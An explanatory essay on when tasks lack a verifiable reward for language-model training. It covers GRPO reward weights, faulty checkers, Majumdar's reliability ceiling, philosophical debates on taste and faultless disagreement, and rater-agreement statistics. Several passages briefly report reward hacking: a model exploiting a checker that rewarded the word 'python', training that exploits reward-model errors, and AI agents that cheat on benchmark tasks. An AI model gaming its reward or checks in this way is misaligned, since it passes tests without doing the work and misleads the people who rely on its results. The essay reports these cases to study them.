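# Tasks that lack a verifiable reward: the tests of single ground truth, expert agreement and computability

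## What is a verifiable reward, and what would it mean for a task to lack one?

A verifiable reward is a training signal for a language model that depends on a check of whether the model's output meets the task's criterion. The check is usually a short program that might compare a number with an answer key, run code against tests, or pass a formal proof to proof-checking software. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It is now a standard way to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work where someone can state in advance what counts as right. Other tasks, such as writing a short story, replying to a person in distress or proposing a research project, seem to offer nothing to check. Whether they lack a verifiable reward depends on what "lack" means, and researchers use the word for several different situations.

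### How the training works

A language model generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters by trial and error. The training software gives the model a prompt, samples several outputs, assigns each a number called its reward, and adjusts the parameters so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable and the others less so. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, summarises the cycle as sampling many answers, updating the model towards the correct ones and repeating, sometimes with hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions.

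The correct answer to the prompt "What is 123 × 98?" is 12,054. If the four sampled answers are 12054, 12055, 12,054 and 12154, the first and third are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0. A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these into weights by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive the weights for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction p of the group earns a 1, each of those outputs gets the weight √((1 − p)/p), and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Here p = 1/2, so the weights are +1, −1, +1, −1. The update raises the probability of the outputs with positive weights and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the weights.

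A single mistake in the check can change the rewards. A program that compares characters might reject 12,054 because the answer key has no comma, which would make the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. A program that is too lenient might accept 12055, which would make them 1, 1, 1, 0. The weights in each case are as follows.

| Sampled answer | Sound check | Check rejects the comma | Check accepts 12055 |
|---|---|---|---|
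| 12054 | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 12055 | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 12,054 | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 12154 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

One wrong reward alters all four weights, because each weight depends on the group's average. When the check rejects the comma, the update pushes the model towards the right product more strongly than before, but also away from commas. When the check accepts 12055, the update favours a wrong answer exactly as much as the right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, describes a real checker with this second flaw, which accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

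The harm a faulty check does depends mainly on whether the model can learn to exploit the fault. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the check wrongly rewarded outputs containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards.

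### Verifiers and reward models

Write x for the prompt, y for the output and V for the verifier, the procedure that takes both and returns accept or reject. The reward is then

r(x, y) = 1 if V accepts y as an answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

The goal of training is to raise the average of r over the training prompts and the outputs that the model samples for them, which is the share of outputs that V accepts. The formula also covers models that act over many steps. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, y is a complete sequence of actions, and the verifier gives it a single 0 or 1. Any number of outputs can earn a 1. A request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number has countless correct solutions, and a verifier that runs tests will accept any program that passes them. The formula doesn't guarantee that V is right, so the reward follows the task's criterion only as closely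 as V does.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets its scores from a reward model. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from thousands of these picks to score each output, so that the gap between two scores predicts which output a person would choose. Lambert illustrates the difference with two prompts. One asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program only has to check whether the final answer is 77. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. Scoring that explanation means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, with no definitive answer to compare it with.

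A reward model's score predicts which output a person would choose, and people's choices are not very consistent. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, an early and influential use of the method, pairs of hired raters agreed on the better output in roughly 73% of cases, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, and the reward model predicted a person's choice correctly about 70% of the time. Training against a reward model also tends to exploit its errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for practitioners, gives this as a reason to prefer a program wherever one is available, and adds that a program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time.

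According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of both methods from a statistical perspective, the hard part of using a verifier is producing a correct output at all, whereas the hard part of using human comparisons is estimating a hidden quantity from noisy choices. If every sampled answer to a difficult problem earns a 0, every reward equals the group's average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

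### Where the name came from and how widely labs use the method

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from *Tülu 3* (November 2024), a set of openly released models and training recipes from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, who was part of that project, recalls that the team first meant to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a checking function can approve an output even when no single reference answer exists, as with code. The underlying idea of rewarding correct answers is much older and is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, showed what it could do for language models at scale, and other developers followed quickly.

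Reinforcement learning has since grown from a minor final step into one of the largest parts of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the computing time spent on reinforcement learning with the time spent on pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and more than 170% for Beam, a model from October 2026. The same lecture reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training took 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by the end of 2026, up from 5% at the start of 2024. These figures cover every kind of reward, so the share that rests on verifiable rewards is smaller by an unknown amount, though it is unlikely to be small. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to plan research, calls reinforcement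 learning with verifiable rewards the dominant method for teaching models to reason after pre-training, and Gupta and Joshi find that most open reasoning models were trained with it.

### Wei's five properties

With so much training resting on checks, it matters which tasks can supply one. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei published *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay that has shaped how people in the field talk about this. Wei starts from the observation that some solutions are far easier to check than to find. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, while some diets would take years. The essay then names five properties that make a task easy to train on:

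1. Objective truth: "everyone agrees what good solutions are".
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei goes on to predict that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

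Of the properties on this list, only "objective truth" bears on whether there is anything to check. The others describe the check itself: speed and scale concern the resources it takes, and low noise concerns its reliability. A continuous reward gives the model a finer signal than pass or fail, which helps with goals like making a program run faster, but Wei notes that most popular benchmarks don't have one.

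That item's label and explanation describe different things, since whether a solution is objectively good is separate from whether everyone agrees that it is. A panel of experts can share a mistake, and a gap in a 300-page proof is there even if half the referees miss it. Quality and agreement go together in sudoku and competition mathematics, so the essay loses little by merging them there. For fiction or research proposals, the main question is whether they go together at all.

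### Costly, unbuilt and impossible checks

Other definitions in the field are just as inconsistent. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) call a task verifiable when correctness can be measured objectively "against a definitive ground truth", and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. Under this definition, a task is either verifiable or not. Kyars, however, treats verifiability as a matter of degree in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a book on the method, by calling writing "extremely unverifiable". People who call a task unverifiable may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

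Sometimes people who say a task lacks a verifiable reward mean that checking the result takes a lot of time or work. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test on a population. Mathematics has milder cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has a separate category for problems where a simple rule cannot tell whether two expressions are equal, so the check takes some reasoning. The paper still classes these problems as verifiable, and rightly so. A slow check may be useless for training, which needs thousands of verdicts, but a large enough trial would still show whether the diet helps.

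In other cases nobody has built the check yet. Competition problems became easy to grade once someone wrote an answer key, and programming exercises once someone wrote the tests. Building a check for newer tasks can take a lot of work. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on models that operate software through its graphical interface, each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a verifier that fit together. The verifier must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a correctly finished one. Writing these by hand was so laborious that the team automated it, with a second stage to test whether each verifier matched the instruction.

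A badly built check can also make a task look impossible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open family of models, reports running four attempts at each task and examining the tasks where every attempt failed. The most common cause of false failures was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the verifier, which made the verifier accept the flawed solution and reject every correct answer.

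Many checks can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Such a check can still supply a useful reward. An (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, proposes training on the rejections alone and treating accepted outputs as unknown. On code, logic and mathematics benchmarks, this beat methods that also treated accepted outputs as correct.

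The remaining complaint is that no check could exist, even with unlimited money and effort, and only this complaint describes a fundamental lack. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) helps isolate it by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty about the right output. A resolvable gap is uncertainty that more information would remove. For example, the right French translation of "you" is uncertain until one knows whether the speaker is addressing a friend or a judge. A subjective gap is the uncertainty that remains once all the relevant information is in. The paper argues that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate across a task with a subjective gap. This is because fully informed people would still give different verdicts on the same output, while the verifier can give only one.

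Even without a subjective gap, a check could be impossible, because there might be a definite verdict that no program can work out. And it is often unclear from the outside whether a gap is subjective, since people also disagree when some of them are mistaken.

### The three tests

Three separate tests keep these possibilities apart.

- **Single ground truth:** for each prompt and output there is one correct verdict on whether the output meets the criterion, whoever does the judging.
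- **Expert agreement:** competent judges who work independently reach the same verdict.
- **Computability:** some program returns the correct verdict, in finite time, for every prompt and output.

A verifier that never errs requires a correct verdict and a program that computes it, so it depends on single ground truth and computability. Expert agreement is a separate test, and the only one of the three that researchers can measure directly, by giving several judges the same outputs and counting how often their verdicts match. For many tasks, it is also the main evidence that a correct verdict exists.

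## Is there a single correct verdict on each output?

To pass the test of single ground truth, a task must have one correct verdict on each output, but it can have many correct answers. Programs that sort a list of numbers may differ in their variable names, layout and method, but each one either sorts every list correctly or doesn't, so if two people disagree about whether a particular program does, one of them is mistaken.

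Let v(x, y) be the correct verdict on output y as an answer to prompt x. For the sorting program, those two inputs are enough. For a joke, the correct verdict may also depend on who hears it, so we add the judge j as a third input and write v(x, y, j). A task fails the test if changing j can change the correct verdict on even one output.

The number of possible answers doesn't determine whether there is a single correct verdict. "Was Matisse a better painter than Picasso?" allows only yes or no, yet two well-informed people can give opposite answers without any obvious mistake. A correct verdict can also exist without anyone knowing it. An essay that states how many people crossed London Bridge on 1 May 1700 is right or wrong about the number, even if nobody counted.

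### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Subhabrata Majumdar, gives a way to quantify this. It describes a task by three quantities that vary from one occasion to the next: the prompt X, the target output Y, and any background information relevant to the output but missing from the prompt.

The numbers come from information theory. Entropy, written H(Y), measures how uncertain the output is, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Four equally likely outputs have an entropy of 2 bits, because one question narrows four to two and another narrows two to one. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that learning X removes on average. Majumdar's "reliability ceiling" is the ratio of the two:

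R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

So R* is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. If R* is 1, the prompt fully determines the output. Majumdar proves that no model, however large, can exceed the ceiling, because a model given only the prompt can't recover information that isn't in it.

The shortfall splits into the resolvable gap, which more information would close, and the subjective gap, which no information would close:

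1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Suppose an advertising agency must choose one of four slogans for each job. Before anyone reads the client's brief, all four are equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The brief always rules out two, which removes 1 bit. In half of all jobs, the client's brand guide settles the choice between the remaining two, perhaps by banning puns, so it removes another 0.5 bits on average. In the other half, the choice depends on the reader's taste, which accounts for the last 0.5 bits on average.

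- R* = 1 / 2 = 0.5
- δ_r = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25
- δ_u = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25

A model that sees only the brief will pick the right slogan half the time, and one that also sees the guide will pick it three-quarters of the time. R* is a share of bits, not a success rate. If there were sixteen slogans and the brief cut them to four, R* would still be 0.5, but a model with only the brief would be right a quarter of the time.

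Majumdar also proves that extra context, such as retrieved documents or worked examples, can raise the ceiling by at most δ_r. In the slogan case, the ceiling can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.75. The remaining 0.25 also rules out a perfect deterministic verifier. If readers split evenly between two slogans on a job the guide doesn't cover, a program that accepts only one slogan gives the wrong verdict for half the readers, and a program that accepts both is wrong about one slogan for every reader.

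The two gaps sort tasks into three classes.

| Class | Gaps | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δ_r = 0 and δ_u = 0 | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | δ_r > 0 and δ_u = 0 | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | δ_u > 0 | Creative writing, open-ended advice, rhetoric tied to a particular culture |

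Tasks that sound alike can land in different classes. Majumdar contrasts writing a legal contract with writing a persuasive legal argument.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula for R* measures uncertainty about the output, whereas the test is about the verdict. Many different programs can satisfy a request for a sorting program, so a literal calculation would put R* below 1 for a task that clearly passes the test. Majumdar avoids this by counting programs as the same output if they meet the same specification. That works well for code. To do the same for short stories, we would first have to decide which stories are equally good, and whether there is a correct answer to that is the question at issue.

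The line between the two gaps has a similar problem. Majumdar lists a user's style preferences as resolvable, since someone could tell the model about them, and aesthetic judgement as unresolvable. The slogan reader's taste could fit either category, but it looks like a style preference if the agency can call the reader and ask. The 0.25 then moves from δ_u to δ_r, and an "unverifiable" task becomes an "ideally verifiable" one, although the slogans, the brief and the reader haven't changed.

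Majumdar describes subjective information as having no fixed value, but the formula for δ_u treats it, like resolvable information, as a variable with a definite value on each occasion. The mathematics therefore can't be used to tell the two apart, so the analyst has to decide which information is subjective before calculating anything.

Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, but offers indirect evidence from benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the best models' scores have bunched together well below the maximum. Where scores have bunched together on mathematics benchmarks with exact checkers, they are nearly perfect. A permanent subjective gap in writing would explain this difference, but so could noisy grading of writing, or leading models that all write badly in the same way.

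### Naming the judge

The slogan example suggests that whenever the correct verdict depends on the judge, the task can name the judge. "Is this joke funny?" becomes "Is this joke funny to Maria?", and v(x, y, j) becomes v(x, y, Maria), which varies only with x and y. Whether Maria finds the joke funny is a fact about her, so a prediction that she will laugh is right or wrong even if humour is entirely a matter of taste.

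The criterion may need to specify the occasion as well as the person, because Maria might laugh on Friday but not on Monday, or at the first hearing but not the third. The task's author also has to decide what sort of judge to name. In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel gives several ways to interpret "Matisse is better than Picasso". It could mean that the speaker prefers Matisse, that the standards of the speaker's group favour Matisse, or that the standards of the experts whom society recognises do. These interpretations can lead to different verdicts on the same two painters, so each defines a different task.

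Kölbel doesn't think any of these means the same as the original claim. Someone might believe on Monday that Matisse is the better painter and also, correctly, that they prefer Matisse. After studying more paintings on Tuesday, they might decide that the first belief was false but still think the second was true. This would make no sense if the two beliefs had the same content.

Crispin Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, draws a related distinction between calling food delicious and calling it delicious by one's own standards. If a guest says stewed rhubarb is delicious and nobody else at the table likes it, the others can fairly ask how it can be delicious if only one person enjoys it. The question would not undermine the claim that rhubarb was delicious by the guest's own standards. People often retreat to the modest claim when the bold one is challenged,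 which would be pointless if the two were the same.

Naming a judge therefore gives a training task a single verdict by changing its criterion. A reward for jokes that Maria finds funny would remain correct even if Maria later decided that her sense of humour had been childish. That criterion is fine for writing Maria a birthday card, but less suitable for training a model to write good comedy.

### Hume's true judges

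Perhaps some judges are better than others, so that their verdict is correct for everybody. The most famous defence of this idea is *Of the Standard of Taste*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The essay begins with the opposing view, that a thousand people can have different feelings about a poem and all be equally right, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. If they held different opinions about a matter of fact, only one would be true.

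Hume thinks the equality of tastes has limits. People accept it when two works are close in merit, but not when they are far apart. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would sound as absurd as someone who claimed a molehill was as high as a mountain.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one judge can be better than another. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. In Hume's account, good critics likewise detect qualities in a work that others miss. They also have practice, experience of comparing works, sound understanding and freedom from prejudice. Such people are rare, and for Hume their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

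These critics may be hard to recognise. Hume replies that who they are is a question of fact, to be argued over with evidence like any other. A more serious objection is that the key shows only that the wine tasted of leather and iron, not that a trace of leather makes a wine worse, or that people with sensitive palates should decide which wines are good. Wright doubts that anybody really believes in "well-qualified" judges of basic matters of taste, such as whether rhubarb is delicious. Hume's account is more convincing for literature, where a critic can point out an inconsistency in the plot or a borrowed image that other readers can then see for themselves.

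Hume accepts that the standard can't settle every question, because even excellent critics differ in temperament and in the customs of their time and country. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume finds no fault in any of these preferences and thinks no standard could decide between them.

This concession matters for the test because a single task can contain both sorts of comparison. "Which of these two poems is better?" may have one correct verdict when the poems are by Milton and Ogilby, but none when they are by Ovid and Horace. The task strictly fails the test, which requires a single verdict in every case. Some comparisons of poems still have a correct answer, though, and a check could reward a model correctly on pairs where one poem is clearly better.

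### Kölbel and disagreement without a mistake

Hume's readers of Ovid and Tacitus seem to disagree without anybody being wrong. Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one of Kölbel's examples, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite, though both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully.

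There is a short argument that this is impossible:

1. Suppose Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
2. Suppose Matisse isn't better. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Nothing in the argument is specific to painting, so if it is sound, it applies to every dispute over whether an output meets a criterion. Jokes and poems would then pass the single-verdict test as easily as sums, and there would be a correct verdict on whether rhubarb is delicious, even if nobody could discover it.

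Some philosophers accept this. Kölbel objects that their view leaves an obvious difference unexplained. Two people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

Kölbel replaces the third step with the view that a claim is true or false from a perspective, and that a person makes a mistake only by believing something untrue from their own perspective. Differences in perspective never affect whether a claim about the number of chairs in a room is true, but they can affect whether a claim about chocolate ice cream is true, so Olivia might rightly call it delicious while Felicity rightly denies it.

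Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, argues that this kind of theory has to lose either the faultlessness or the disagreement. If Olivia assesses Felicity's belief from her own perspective, the belief is false and Felicity is at fault. If she assesses it from Felicity's perspective, the belief is true, but Olivia can say so without giving up anything she thinks herself, so they no more disagree than someone in New York who says the weather is stifling and someone in Scotland who says it is cool.

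I think that is a good objection to the claim that they disagree, but a much weaker one to the idea that verdicts can vary.

It hardly matters for training whether Olivia and Felicity's difference counts as a "disagreement". If Kölbel is right, the verdict function needs a perspective as its third input, and a verifier that gives everyone the same verdict will be wrong for someone.

Examples like this one can't decide the matter alone. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used them as evidence both for and against the view that there are objective facts about taste. Not everyone shares the intuition behind them, either. Wright points to many experiments in which ordinary people tended to treat matters of taste as objective.

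### Wright and cognitive command

Wright's own proposal starts from what we can infer about people when they disagree. If two diners agree to leave a 12% tip but calculate different amounts, we know before checking that at least one of them miscalculated, pressed a wrong key or used a faulty phone. But we can't know in advance that a dispute about whether rhubarb tastes good involves such an error.

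Wright turned this contrast into a criterion called cognitive command in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) and restated it in *On Being in a Quandary* (2001). A subject has cognitive command if its nature alone guarantees that any difference of opinion involves a cognitive shortcoming in someone, such as poor evidence or bad reasoning. Differences that come from vagueness, or from how much evidence people demand to believe something, don't count. The idea is that judging facts resembles taking photographs. If two photographs of one scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it.

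Timothy Williamson objected that every subject trivially meets the condition of cognitive command. Rhubarb can't be both delicious and disgusting, so if one person thinks it delicious and another thinks it disgusting, at least one of them has an untrue opinion, which is surely a cognitive shortcoming. This objection is close to the argument against faultless disagreement, and it would make cognitive command useless for telling taste from fact.

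Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, replies that the objection shows only that the two opinions aren't both true. It doesn't follow that one of them in particular is untrue, unless one already assumes that there is a fact about rhubarb to be wrong about. The reply relies on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't allow the inference from "it is not the case that neither is mistaken" to "one or the other is mistaken". Kölbel finds this unsatisfying because one still can't say that neither person is mistaken, and can only decline to say that somebody is. By 2021 Wright had also concluded that the intuitionistic approach doesn't give a satisfactory account.

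Another repair is to define a shortcoming more strictly, as a flaw in how someone reached their opinion that an outsider could spot without taking sides. Mistyping a number on a phone qualifies, but disliking rhubarb doesn't. This version is the most useful for assessing a task because it gives an investigator something to look for when two judges differ.

It can miss real errors, though. Wright describes two scientists who reach conflicting theories through good scientific method. Neither has done anything wrong that an outsider could identify, yet if there is a fact of the matter, at least one theory is false. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, similarly argues that people with the same information and standards can disagree without epistemic fault even though only one is right. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*,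 likewise argues that both sides may follow the rules for forming beliefs while one of them believes something false.

So a disagreement between two blameless judges doesn't prove there is no single verdict. In the scientific case, Wright responds by counting a false belief as a shortcoming in itself, provided we are entitled to think there is a fact to be wrong about. But then we need an independent reason to think there is such a fact, and cognitive command can't supply one.

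### Vagueness and missing information

Many disagreements that look like differences of taste have simpler causes, such as missing information. Given the request "Write a short, funny message for a colleague who is leaving," two judges might give opposite verdicts on the same message because one assumes the colleague is retiring happily and the other assumes the company has just fired them. Once the judges know why the colleague is leaving, they may agree, and each original verdict may have been right for the situation that judge assumed.

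They might also disagree about whether a 60-word message is "short", because the word is vague. Wright illustrates vagueness with a shade on the border between red and purple. Competent speakers may call it either, and it would be odd to insist that one of them must be wrong. The person requesting the message can choose a limit of 50 words, which gives every message a definite verdict on length but doesn't show what "short" really meant.

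Vague words still have clear cases. Wright observes that anyone who refuses to call certain shades red has either poor eyesight or a poor grasp of the word, whereas there is no flavour that everyone must call delicious. Similarly, a three-word message is short, and a judge who denies it has misunderstood the request. It is harder to think of a message that every competent judge must find funny. But some differences in the quality of writing may be as clear as any difference in length, as Hume's comparison of Milton and Ogilby suggests.

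Even when the request specifies the reason for leaving and the word limit, the judges may disagree about whether the message is "funny". One of them may have made a mistake. Kölbel gives the example of a man who ranks one film star as prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like, and who might change his mind on seeing a photograph. Similarly, a judge who missed a pun in the farewell message might change their mind once it is pointed out. If both judges understand the pun and one still isn't amused, the verdict most likely depends on the judge, and the request needs to specify whom the message should amuse.

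## What does agreement among experts show?

When two people disagree about a joke, it can be hard to tell whether they have different senses of humour or one of them has missed something. Counting how often they disagree is much easier, but judges can share a mistake, and some impressive-looking agreement figures mean very little.

### Choosing the judges

To apply the test of expert agreement, an investigator has to decide who is competent, what counts as independent, what the judges will see and how much agreement is enough.

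The standard of competence can't depend on the judges' verdicts, because every task would pass if dissenting from the panel made a judge incompetent. A workable standard comes from Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that test how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) argues that a reviewer should be able to solve the task and should have written one before. An earlier generation of the benchmark assigned reviewers at random. They could suggest small improvements, but those don't fix a task built on a bad idea. In Bercovich's experience, subject experts are good at finding problems but can rarely certify that a task is correct, because that also requires foreseeing the many ways an AI agent might reach the answer or cheat.

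Judges are independent only if they don't confer or see each other's verdicts. They also need the same prompt, output and background information. Giving them an answer key will raise agreement, but that agreement shows only that they can compare an output with a key.

Experts may also rely on conventions that the prompt leaves out. Bercovich describes a recurring argument in which a reviewer calls a task underspecified and its author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. Bercovich proposes a rule that the author must cite an authoritative source.

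Strictly, the judges should agree on every output. Real panels seldom do, so researchers measure how close they come.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. But judges can agree by chance. If two judges each accept 95% of outputs at random, they will give the same verdict about 90% of the time.

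Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement we would expect if each judge kept their own acceptance rate but handed out verdicts at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. The two panels below each have two judges and 100 outputs.

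| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 25 | 0 |
| Only the first judge accepts | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second judge accepts | 15 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | −0.05 |

In panel A, each judge accepts 60 of 100 outputs. By chance, both would accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the outputs and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52%. They actually agree on 70%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.375. In panel B, each judge accepts 95 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. The judges actually agree on 90%, so κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ −0.05.

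Panel B has the higher percentage agreement, but its judges never reject the same output. That matters for training, because a model learns from the difference between good and bad outputs, and these judges give no sign that they can agree on which are bad. The evidence that they can't agree is also weak, because each judge rejected only five outputs. If they had two rejections in common, kappa would have been 0.37, almost the same as panel A's. A fairer experiment would include more bad outputs.

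### Larger panels and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa handles only two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them, even if some judges skip some outputs. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the verdicts and paired them at random, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Panel A's judges disagree on 30% of outputs. Their 200 verdicts consist of 120 acceptances and 80 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 48.2% of the time, and α = 1 − 0.30 / 0.482 ≈ 0.38. For panel B, α is again about −0.05. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, the usual version squares the difference, so a 3 against an 8 counts 25 times as much as a 3 against a 4.

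Another measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. Suppose one judge gives three essays 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. The essays' average scores are 3, 5 and 7, which have a variance of 4. The judges' averages are 4 and 6, which have a variance of 2. Nothing else varies, so the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. A second version ignores constant differences between judges, so here it equals 1, the maximum.

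The right version depends on how the training uses the scores. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each reward, so it would produce identical weights from either judge's scores. If the training instead accepted every essay with at least 6 marks, it would accept one essay using the first judge's scores and two using the second's.

### Why the cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often label kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". For alpha, a common rule is to rely on data with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

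These numbers don't come from a theorem, and the same judges can score above or below them depending on what share of the outputs is good. Two judges who each give the correct verdict 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of outputs whatever that share is. Yet their kappa is 0.64 ("substantial") if half the outputs are good and only 0.25 ("fair") if 95% are.

How much agreement is enough also depends on how the verdicts will be used. In one of the experiments on faulty checks described earlier, a model learned almost as much with 40% of its rewards flipped as with none flipped. That much disagreement would be unacceptable in an exam that decides who may practise medicine.

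### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even perfect agreement doesn't make a verdict true. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of outputs, and so do two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time. Kappa and alpha can't distinguish these pairs because they are calculated from the verdicts alone.

Theoretical computer science has a recent example of experts agreeing on something false, involving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try, which is about a billion when n is 30. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in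 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. A better algorithm might make c smaller, but the time would still grow exponentially.

Theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive many other results about which problems are hard. Gasarch called it "widely believed" in a draft from about 2024, which later appeared in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The draft's main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, which Gasarch noted was not mathematical evidence. The better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP had further support, because an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give efficient algorithms for a huge family of other problems. Gasarch wished for a similar theorem to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but doubted that one was possible.

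In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the hypothesis false. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies' proofs have also been written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes another from a month later.

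*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two similar beliefs in the same month. The first was that no algorithm could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The paper gives an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. The paper's algorithm for this takes about n^2.9995.

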